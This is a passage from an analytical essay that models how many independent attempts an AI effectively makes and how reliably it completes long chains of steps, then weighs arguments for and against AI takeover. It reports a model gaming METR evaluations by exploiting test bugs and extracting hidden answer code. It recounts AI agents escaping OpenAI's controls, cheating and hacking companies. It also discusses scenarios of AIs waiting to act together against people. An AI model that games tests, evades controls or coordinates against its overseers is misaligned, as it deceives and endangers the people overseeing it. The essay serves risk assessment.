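The models' responses were about four times as long as the people's, but cutting every response to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and different people. The study couldn't ask one person the same question 50 times, so nobody knows whether a person would repeat themselves as much as a model does. But the first and last rows are the relevant ones for comparing M runs of one AI with N different people.

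Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

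It matters whether the extra attempts come from rerunning one model or from switching to another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of various quantities. A model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average. But the averages tended to be wrong in the same direction across models, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to a few enormous errors. More runs average out the variation within a model but don't reduce the error the models share.

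Bay and Yearick found the same kind of independence between runs on mathematics problems. Rerunning a model in a new session hardly changed its success rate on a given problem. Each run was like another toss of the same biased coin, so if a model almost never solves a problem, a thousand runs may not help.

### Turning similarity into an effective number of attempts

A similarity of 0.857 between two texts doesn't directly give an effective number of attempts, because it measures how close the texts are in meaning, not in quality. Two nearly identical proofs may differ in a single step that makes one of them wrong. Correlations between errors are more useful for estimating the effective number of attempts.

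Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With correlation r, n votes are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On this and two similar datasets, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

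That formula applies to averages and votes. Similar attempts are worth much more if someone can pick out the best one, because a single exceptional attempt is enough. If quality follows a bell curve and every pair of attempts has a correlation of 0.39, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is 2.5 SDs above average, compared with 3.2 if they were independent. About 100 independent attempts would do as well. In an average or a vote, the same 1,000 attempts would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

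Even the figure of 100 depends on the strong assumptions that a correlation between different models also applies to the AI's own attempts, and that a correlation between right-or-wrong marks is the same as a correlation in quality. Marks don't show how narrowly an attempt succeeded or failed, which usually makes the correlation look smaller. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.53 between 67 models' marks on a set of mathematics problems, but 0.78 after estimating the underlying bell curves. With a correlation of 0.78, a thousand attempts would be equivalent to only nine or ten independent ones.

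Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently, so every pair has zero correlation. If the number of wrong models on each question is always even, all three are never wrong at once, but if it is always odd, all three are wrong a quarter of the time.

In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while the bell-curve model predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, but it suggests that an effective number based on pairs can miss failures that every model shares. The share of questions that every model failed also depended on the test's format. For 79 science questions, it was practically zero in multiple-choice form and 12.7% when the models had to write their own answers.

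People also tend to fail on the same problems, as the eight teams in Epoch AI's contest did, so their attempts should also count as fewer than the same number of independent ones. The reduction is probably smaller than for AI because people's answers vary much more, but none of these studies measured the quality of the best human and AI attempts on the same difficult task. Asking the AI for different approaches or using several models can also reduce the overlap among its attempts. Chen found that voting across a mix of equally accurate models beat voting across repeated answers from the best one by about 2.7 percentage points on average. Adding weaker models usually made the result worse.

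### Rehearsals and attempts in the world

The number of AI attempts, M, can be large only where the AI can make them privately, or where failures in the world do little harm and leave the task unchanged. A mathematician who uses an AI can discard 999 failed proofs and publish the one that works, but someone who sends a client 1,000 different offers can't take back the ones that fail.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI agent's working text from its effects on the world. The agent's operators can always restore the text to an earlier point, but they can undo only some of the effects. They can't undo a settled payment, for example, or recover deleted data that had no backup.

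Physical work is harder to repeat than software work. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), some physical experiments cannot be reset, and others need a specially built reset procedure to make trials comparable. In a test of coding agents on simulated robots, 66% of the successes the paper examines began from a saved state. Saved states, which real hardware does not have, let the agent retry a difficult stage without repeating everything before it.

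*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that most methods for giving agents repeated attempts assume a resettable copy of the environment, which is hard to get for systems that are shared or managed by someone else. It instead lets the agent read the real system without changing it, and simulates what each possible action would do. *EnvACE* (2026) trains a model to simulate the results of its own actions. The model rehearses a task N times, reviews the rehearsals, and then carries it out once.

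Rehearsing plans in a simulation is more useful the more accurate the simulation is. Suppose an agent rehearses 1,000 plans and carries out the one that scores best. If simulated and real quality follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen plan will on average be 1.6 SDs better than a typical one. Trying about 12 plans in the real world and keeping the best would do as well. Simulations are probably least accurate when the outcome depends on how other people respond, especially if they have reason to behave unpredictably.

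When an attempt in the world fails visibly, the failure can also prevent the next one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of ending the opportunity, for example because somebody notices and changes the locks. The chance of ever succeeding is then

p/(p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures never end the opportunity, the AI is certain to succeed eventually. Its chance falls to 53% if one failure in ten ends the opportunity, and to 18% if half of them do. If every failure does, the AI gets only one attempt, however many copies of it are running.

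## Several successes in a row: how the risk of failure grows

Some plans work only if every step succeeds. Even a fairly reliable agent can be likely to fail at such a plan when there are many steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete a ten-step plan only about 35% of the time.

### The product rule

The chance that a whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, where the chance of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have succeeded. For three steps:

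P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

This rule is always true. If every step has the same chance p, whatever happened before, the chance of completing k steps is p^k.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 80% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
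| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chain of steps can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of success and one has a 50% chance, the chance of completing all ten is 46%. Making the nine 99% steps certain to succeed would raise it only to 50%.

### A chain of contests against the best of many

Suppose that at each step the AI has to beat the best of N human attempts. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution and one attempt by the AI is worth A ordinary ones, it wins a step with probability A/(A + N), which is the same as 1/(1 + N/A). The chance of winning k independent steps is therefore

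(1 + N/A)^(−k)

The table starts from an AI with an even chance at each step and shows what happens as its advantage grows.

| Extra advantage, in SDs | A divided by N | One step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 3.6 | 100 | 99% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 5.4 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Having to win several steps in a row greatly lowers the chance of success for an AI that is about level with the best human attempt, but lowers it only slightly for one that is far ahead. To have a 90% chance of winning a single step, the AI needs A to be 9 times N. To have a 90% chance of winning ten in a row, it needs a 98.95% chance at each step, so A must be about 94 times N, which is about 10.5 times as large as for a single step. Since A = e^(a/b), where a is the advantage and b is the scale of the luck, the advantage must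 increase by 2.35b, or 1.8 SDs.

Small chances of failure roughly add up. An AI that is far ahead fails at each step with a probability of about N/A, so it fails at least once in k steps with a probability of about kN/A. Multiplying A by k keeps the overall risk at about N/A, and this requires an extra advantage of b ln k. Going from ten steps to 100 requires only another 2.3b.

If scores follow a bell curve, the extra advantage needed to win ten steps in a row instead of one is even smaller. Against the best of eight billion people, an AI whose scores vary as much as a person's needs an advantage of 7.7 SDs for a 90% chance of winning one step and 8.8 SDs for the same chance of winning all ten. A perfectly steady AI needs 6.7 SDs for one step and 7.0 for all ten.

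These figures assume the AI has the same advantage at every step. If A is 1,000 times N at nine steps but only equal to N at the tenth, the chance of winning all ten is just under 50%. An AI that is far ahead in most fields but ordinary in one will do badly on any chain that includes a step in that field.

### When one cause affects every step

It is often unclear how capable an AI is at the kind of work a plan involves. Suppose it is equally likely to be strong, with a 99% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 50% chance. The strong AI would complete a ten-step plan about 90% of the time and the weak one almost never, so the overall chance of success is about 45%. Using the average chance per step, 74.5%, for all ten steps would wrongly give 5%.

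The product rule gives the same answer if each step's probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. The first step has a 74.5% chance of success. Success there is evidence that the AI is strong, so the chance rises to 83% for the second step and 89% for the third. An AI that has won the first nine steps is almost certainly the strong one, so its chance at the tenth is about 99%. Using 74.5% for every step is a mistake because it ignores the evidence from earlier successes.

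Luck that lasts through the whole chain has a similar effect. Suppose the AI's luck is drawn once for all ten steps, while the luck of the human attempts varies from step to step. The AI then has to beat 10N human attempts with a single draw, so its chance of winning all ten steps is A/(A + 10N). If A equals N, this raises its chance from 0.1%, when its luck is new at each step, to 9%. The effect is very small when the AI is far ahead. If A is 100 times N, its chance rises only from 90.5% to 90.9%.

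Success can also make later steps harder. A chess player who wins early rounds meets stronger opponents, and a company that takes customers from its rivals gives them a reason to respond. If the chance of success starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point after each step, the chance of completing ten steps is 57%, compared with 90% if it had stayed at 99%.

### Retries and alternative routes

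Many failures only cause a delay, but the simple calculation treats every failure as final. If an attempt at a step succeeds with probability p and a failure ends the plan with probability d, the earlier formula for repeated attempts, p/(p + (1 − p)d), gives the chance of eventually getting past the step. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, this is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. A plan with ten such steps succeeds 16% of the time, about 165 times as often as it would without retries.

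| Chance that a failure ends the plan | Ten steps at 50% per attempt | Ten steps at 90% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 50% | 2% | 58% |
| 20% | 16% | 80% |
| 5% | 61% | 95% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |

If a fraction d of failures are fatal and the rest can be retried, retries multiply the odds of success at each step by 1/d. In the Gumbel model the odds are A/N, so recovering from four out of five failures multiplies them by 5, which has the same effect as adding 1.6b to the advantage.

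This assumes that each retry succeeds or fails independently of earlier tries, which is often false for AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each try at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, a second try would raise GPT-5's overall success rate from 50% to 58%, and no number of tries would raise it above about 67%. If each try at every task had an independent 50% chance, two tries would give 75%.

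Alternative routes help too, and they help most if the agent can switch between them partway. With two independent chains of ten steps, where each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one chain succeeds is 58%. If the agent instead has two independent ways to do each of the ten steps, each step has a 99% chance of success and the whole plan has a 90% chance. Both cases involve 20 possible actions, but one failure spoils a whole separate chain, whereas an agent with a spare method at each step can carry on.

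Counting the routes to an outcome can be as misleading as counting the steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that *disjunctive* arguments, which list several ways something could happen, can inflate a probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If each route's true chance is 2%, that chance falls to 18%. The routes may also share a weakness, such as needing the same scarce resource, in which case the extra routes add almost nothing.

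### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% for all six. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, used this forecast as his main example of a mistake that he thinks is common. When he wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

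Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such forecasts:

1. People multiply ordinary probabilities instead of conditional ones. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 in the later stages, not a Trump who had already won a series of primaries. Even people who know the rule find it hard to change their minds enough about an imagined success.
2. They treat every stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the result.
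3. They prefer moderate probabilities. Anyone who is reluctant to go above 90% can be led to a tiny final number by a list with enough stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

The third error depends on how many stages someone divides the event into. If an event with a 50% chance is split into three equally likely stages, each stage must have about a 79% chance. Someone who gives each stage a 50% chance gets 12.5% for the same event.

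This goes too far if it is taken as a rule against ever multiplying stages. The product rule is an identity, so a wrong answer always comes from wrong inputs or from a wrong list of necessary steps. The answer can also be too high. A planner who gives each of ten steps a 99% chance when the truth is 95% will expect to succeed about 90% of the time but will succeed about 60% of the time. People who skip the calculation often overestimate too, because of the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more likely than one of its own parts.

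Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was far more likely than any other. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

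A comment on the same exchange shows why Kaufman's conditional estimates could still have been too low. His figures gave only about a 3% chance that getting someone frozen and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful business. Somebody would then also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. It is hard to adjust about 30 probabilities for everything that success at the earlier steps implies.

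One failed forecast doesn't show how common the error is, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low starting estimate for Trump might have been reasonable. The first error he describes still applies directly to chains of contests. Someone who doubts that an AI can beat the best human attempt even once should have less doubt about the tenth contest, because the tenth matters only if the AI has already won nine. Most of the doubt belongs in the first few contests, though it should shrink less if later ones require quite different abilities.

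### Ord's half-life model

METR has made the most detailed measurements of how AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people, so the horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the AI itself usually finishes much sooner.

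Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. In the model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes a one-hour task 50% of the time, a two-hour task 25% of the time and a three-hour task 12.5% of the time. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps, and it doesn't matter how anyone divides the task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

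High reliability is very expensive in this model. The length of task that an agent completes with probability p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

| Chance of success | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

Ord could check only the first row. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, METR had estimated a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The second horizon is about a quarter of the first instead of a third, but the difference was within the margin of error.

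Each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) divides the horizon by ten, and the horizon must double 3.3 times to return to its previous length. This would take about two years at the rate METR measured in early 2025, one doubling every seven months, and one year at a more recent figure of one doubling every 3.6 months.

### Does the risk of failure really stay constant?

Ord offered the model as a rough regularity and asked for better tests. One standard test lets the risk change during the task by setting the chance of success to 2^(−(t/T)^κ). The risk is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, falls over time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an analysis by Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed his mind, writing in 2026 that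 AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

If the risk of failure falls during a task, an agent with a given 50% horizon succeeds more often at tasks much longer than that horizon, but the tasks it can complete reliably are shorter. With κ = 0.8, it completes a task four times as long as its 50% horizon 12% of the time, twice as often as in Ord's model. The longest task it can complete 99% of the time is 1/200 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 in Ord's model. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, that is 12 minutes instead of 35.

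But it is doubtful that agents get safer as they work. Differences between tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original essay. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for all tasks, its success rate would instead drop from 47% to 22%. The risk therefore seems to fall almost to nothing, although it is constant within each task. Zhao proves that no amount of data would allow curves of the kind METR fits to rule out a risk that rises within each task.

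Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the risk of failure is constant. If it is, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-success horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a κ of about 1.6 within tasks, which means the risk rises as the agent works.

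This conclusion also depends on the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two openly available models, using an artificial task where a program could check each step. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The longer task came with longer lists of input, which seem to have been the largest single cause.

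The result suggests that a model that completes a step 99% of the time on its own may do worse when the step is part of a larger task. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps, as p^k does, can therefore overestimate the chance of completing them all, even if p is accurate for a single step. Zhao's task was synthetic, however, and the models were not the strongest available. An agent that works on each step in a fresh session might also avoid the problem.

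Human working time is also an imperfect measure of the number of steps in a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily with length. It rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In Ord's model, a 30-minute task should offer ten times as many chances to fail as a three-minute one.

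### Catching mistakes before they end the chain

People do better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern, as mixing tasks does for AI, so we can't tell from this data whether people correct mistakes better.

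An agent that repaired nine out of ten of its fatal mistakes would have a half-life ten times as long, equivalent to 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. But Owen Cotton-Barratt's threshold implies that an agent that adds mistakes faster than it removes them makes no progress, however long it works.

For steps with a definite right answer, an agent can correct errors by voting. Suppose it answers each step correctly 99% of the time, and there is one tempting wrong answer. It keeps producing answers to a step until one option is m votes ahead, then moves on. The right option wins with probability

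p^m/(p^m + (1 − p)^m)

An agent that answers each step once has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. If it instead answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, it completes all million steps 36% of the time. With a lead of four votes, it succeeds 99% of the time and needs only a little over four answers per step on average. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per step by about 99, so the number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The advantage needed to win a chain of contests grows in the same way.

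But voting fails on any step where the agent usually gives the wrong answer. If the agent is right only 40% of the time at one of the million steps, voting until one answer leads by four votes picks the right answer there about one time in six. Voting also works only where the agent can produce several answers privately before it acts on one.

### METR's time horizons in 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were barely long enough to measure the leading models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours (uncertainty interval 5.3 to 66 hours), she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set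 of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

At this range, small decisions by the researchers change the result considerably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cheating has a much larger effect. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts, such as extracting hidden code that contained the answer.

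| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. They differ partly because it is unclear what counts as completing a step. For someone who wants working software, a program that passes the tests without working is a failure, and the problem may go unnoticed until a later step depends on that program.

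METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A plan that mixes programming with judgement would therefore be much less likely to succeed than its programming steps alone.

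METR does not report a 99% horizon for any model. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the result. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. The 35 minutes in the table for Ord's model is therefore an extrapolation, although a 99% horizon is the kind of number that matters most for a long chain. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each of ten steps will probably complete all ten, and one with a 90% chance probably won't, but it is hard to tell from a 50% horizon which kind of agent it is.

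### OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents complete tasks its researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that the agents completed 46% without any help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

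The next table multiplies these rates, on the assumption that the tasks are independent, nobody helps and every failure is final.

| Kind of task | One task | Two in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 62% | 9% |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 21% | 0.04% |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 6% | one in a million |

In practice, a failure is rarely final because a researcher can step in. In September, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An agent working against people's wishes would not have people to correct its errors.

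These success rates are much lower than METR's horizons suggest. If a typical task in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group takes three hours, a 46% success rate implies a half-life of about 2.7 hours, compared with the 40 hours of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for an 80% success rate. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data and other benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

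Part of the gap comes from what each organisation measures. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The people METR timed for its human baseline were also new to each task, so they took longer than an experienced employee would. A three-hour task for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code might take a METR contractor a day or more. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

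OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The company was assessing its own products, and The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the success charts in September's report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Both sets of measurements test whether an agent can do a job that a skilled person can already do, which is usually a lower standard than beating the best of many human attempts. An agent that completes fewer than half of such jobs unaided will usually fail to complete several in a row, at least for that kind of work. The rate doubled in seven months, however, and the chance of completing a long chain rises much faster than the success rate on a single step. At 23% per task, an agent completes three tasks in a row about once in 80 tries, and at 46% about once in ten.

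## The argument about AI takeover, premise by premise

People who doubt that an AI could take over human society give several reasons, most of which fit into one argument:

1. A takeover requires several steps, and every one of them has to succeed.
2. People will oppose each step.
3. At each step, the opposition is as good as the best attempt that anyone makes.
4. One AI does not reliably beat the best of so many human attempts.
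5. An AI takeover is therefore unlikely.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on the number of steps and the AI's chance of success at each. The argument also covers only a single attempt. If 50 AIs made independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.

### Slow steps and large numbers

In a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, James Fodor argues that the steps in AI takeover scenarios would be much slower and harder than the scenarios assume. Many scenarios start with an AI that speeds up science by adding a huge amount of intelligence. Fodor replies that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, with no clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Research often has to wait for data or instruments, which more thinking doesn't produce.

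New technology also needs factories, materials and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production. Persuading people may be harder still. Leaders such as Napoleon won followers through personal presence and a record of success, and Fodor doubts that an AI communicating by text or video could inspire the same loyalty. If it paid people instead, governments could freeze its money.

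One reader replied that the number and ability of researchers must matter a great deal, even if other things matter too. In many industries, costs fall predictably as investment accumulates, and a society of AIs that thought and communicated faster than people would also build on its own ideas faster. The mathematical results of October 2026 support this reply for research that needs no laboratory. They don't apply to Fodor's point about factories and testing. However, the F-35 took 15 years under ordinary budgets and procurement rules, and much faster development may be possible.

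Holden Karnofsky, one of the writers Fodor criticises, thinks that AIs could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. He assumes that around 2036 there will be an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and that training it will take far more computing power than running it. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to pay for more.

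If all that mattered were who produced the best attempt, 300 million copies might not be enough. If they and eight billion equally skilled people each made one attempt, the best would come from a copy only about 4% of the time. But most people would be busy with other things. Against ten million active opponents, the copies would produce the best attempt 97% of the time if all attempts were independent. Copies of one model tend to think alike, which lowers that figure. This weakens Karnofsky's case only slightly, because most of the work he describes is ordinary work, and identical copies can do different jobs at the same time.

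His numbers are far larger than any in the evidence so far. Three hundred million is 30,000 times the number of agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. The estimate also rests on a guess about the ratio of training costs to running costs, so it could be much too high or much too low.

Karnofsky also expects people to do much of the slow work. Because AI is profitable, companies would build the computers and give AIs more and more of the economy to run. Fodor's obstacles would seriously delay a lone AI that had to build everything in secret, but they would matter much less to AIs that already managed factories and research laboratories for their owners.

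### Whether defenders need only one success

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and they act together once they have a real chance of winning. He compares this to revolutions, in which people avoid isolated, doomed uprisings and wait for an opportunity. Nobody would oppose a step that looked like ordinary business. In the formula A/(A + N), N is the number of attempts to stop the AI, so it stays at zero until someone sees a reason to try.

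Once people see a reason to stop the AI, they need to block only one of its steps, while the AI needs every step to succeed. But to block a step, somebody has to notice what is happening and be believed, and then enough people have to coordinate and act in time. The table shows how often people would stop an AI that needs five steps if each of these four stages has the same chance of success.

| Chance of success at each link | People stop a given step | AI completes all five steps, if each step is independent | AI completes all five steps, if people stop it at the first step or never |
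|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 25% | 76% |
| 80% | 41% | 7% | 59% |
| 90% | 66% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 81% | 0.02% | 19% |

The last two columns differ so much because people get five separate chances when the steps are independent. If a single cause makes every attempt fail, such as a government that dismisses all warnings, they effectively have only one chance. Sceptics usually assume the steps are close to independent.

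Having more people helps mainly with noticing danger. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of spotting a danger, at least one will spot it 99% of the time. For that person to be believed, others have to pick out the correct warning, which is like picking out the best forecaster before anyone knows the outcome. More people also raise more false alarms, which make a correct warning easier to ignore. Coordination generally gets slower as more people have to agree.

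Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how long this chain can take. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began escaping OpenAI's controls in May. Large waves of online activity followed in June, and the agents began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and in August a METR investigation showed that the situation was worse than the first announcements had implied.

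METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

So people did notice, and they were believed, but four or five months passed between the first escapes and a public hearing. People inside OpenAI may have acted well before the public knew, and Yudkowsky and his co-authors have a reason to stress the delay because they campaign against building superintelligence. By their account, the agents were coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, which is well short of trying to take over. People might respond faster to a more obvious threat, but an AI trying to take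 over would also have more reason to hide.

### Planning when the future is unpredictable

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that an AI may one day far outperform people in many fields. They doubt this would help it much with plans that take years, because the world is too unpredictable. Better models improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but beyond some point even the best model is no more accurate than the seasonal average.

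In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so extra ability helps little. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 SD above the average man, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Doctors scored 1.2 and economists 1.0. If the ability to process information were the key to long-term leadership, leaders should have scored much higher.

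One critic replied that such tests stop being informative at the upper end, where people differ in business sense, charisma and other skills that the tests don't measure. The scores also come from a narrow range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about an agent far outside that range.

The same critic objected to the comparison with weather. Weather fluctuates around a stable average, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries. An agent could plan to accumulate more of both without predicting particular events. Barak answered that simple rules best capture the predictable part of such trends, and that people can use those rules as well as an AI can. Neither side proved its claim. But Karnofsky's scenario needs little long-range prediction, since AIs that wait for an opportunity don't have to know when it will come.

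Barak and Edelman also argue that the AI's real opponents would be people with AI tools. They distinguish AI that sets long-term strategies from "short-term" AI, which produces things that people can judge on their merits, such as a program or a bridge design. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little or no advantage. A takeover would require AIs with long-term goals to be much more powerful than short-term AI in several key areas, and they see little evidence for this.

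The Gumbel model shows how much these two arguments could matter. Suppose an AI's lead makes each of its attempts worth a million ordinary ones, so it beats the best of 10,000 human attempts 99% of the time. If luck matters twice as much for both sides, the same lead makes each attempt worth only 1,000 ordinary ones, the square root of a million, and the AI wins 9% of the time. Tools that closed half the gap in ability would have the same effect.

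It is unclear whether people can use such tools well enough. Barak thought attackers and defenders would keep competing in computer security, with AI helping both. The critic pointed out that people have to tell a short-term AI exactly what to do, and that "prevent intrusions" is hard to specify completely. Even if a program is mathematically proven secure, an attacker can exploit a hardware flaw that the proof doesn't cover.

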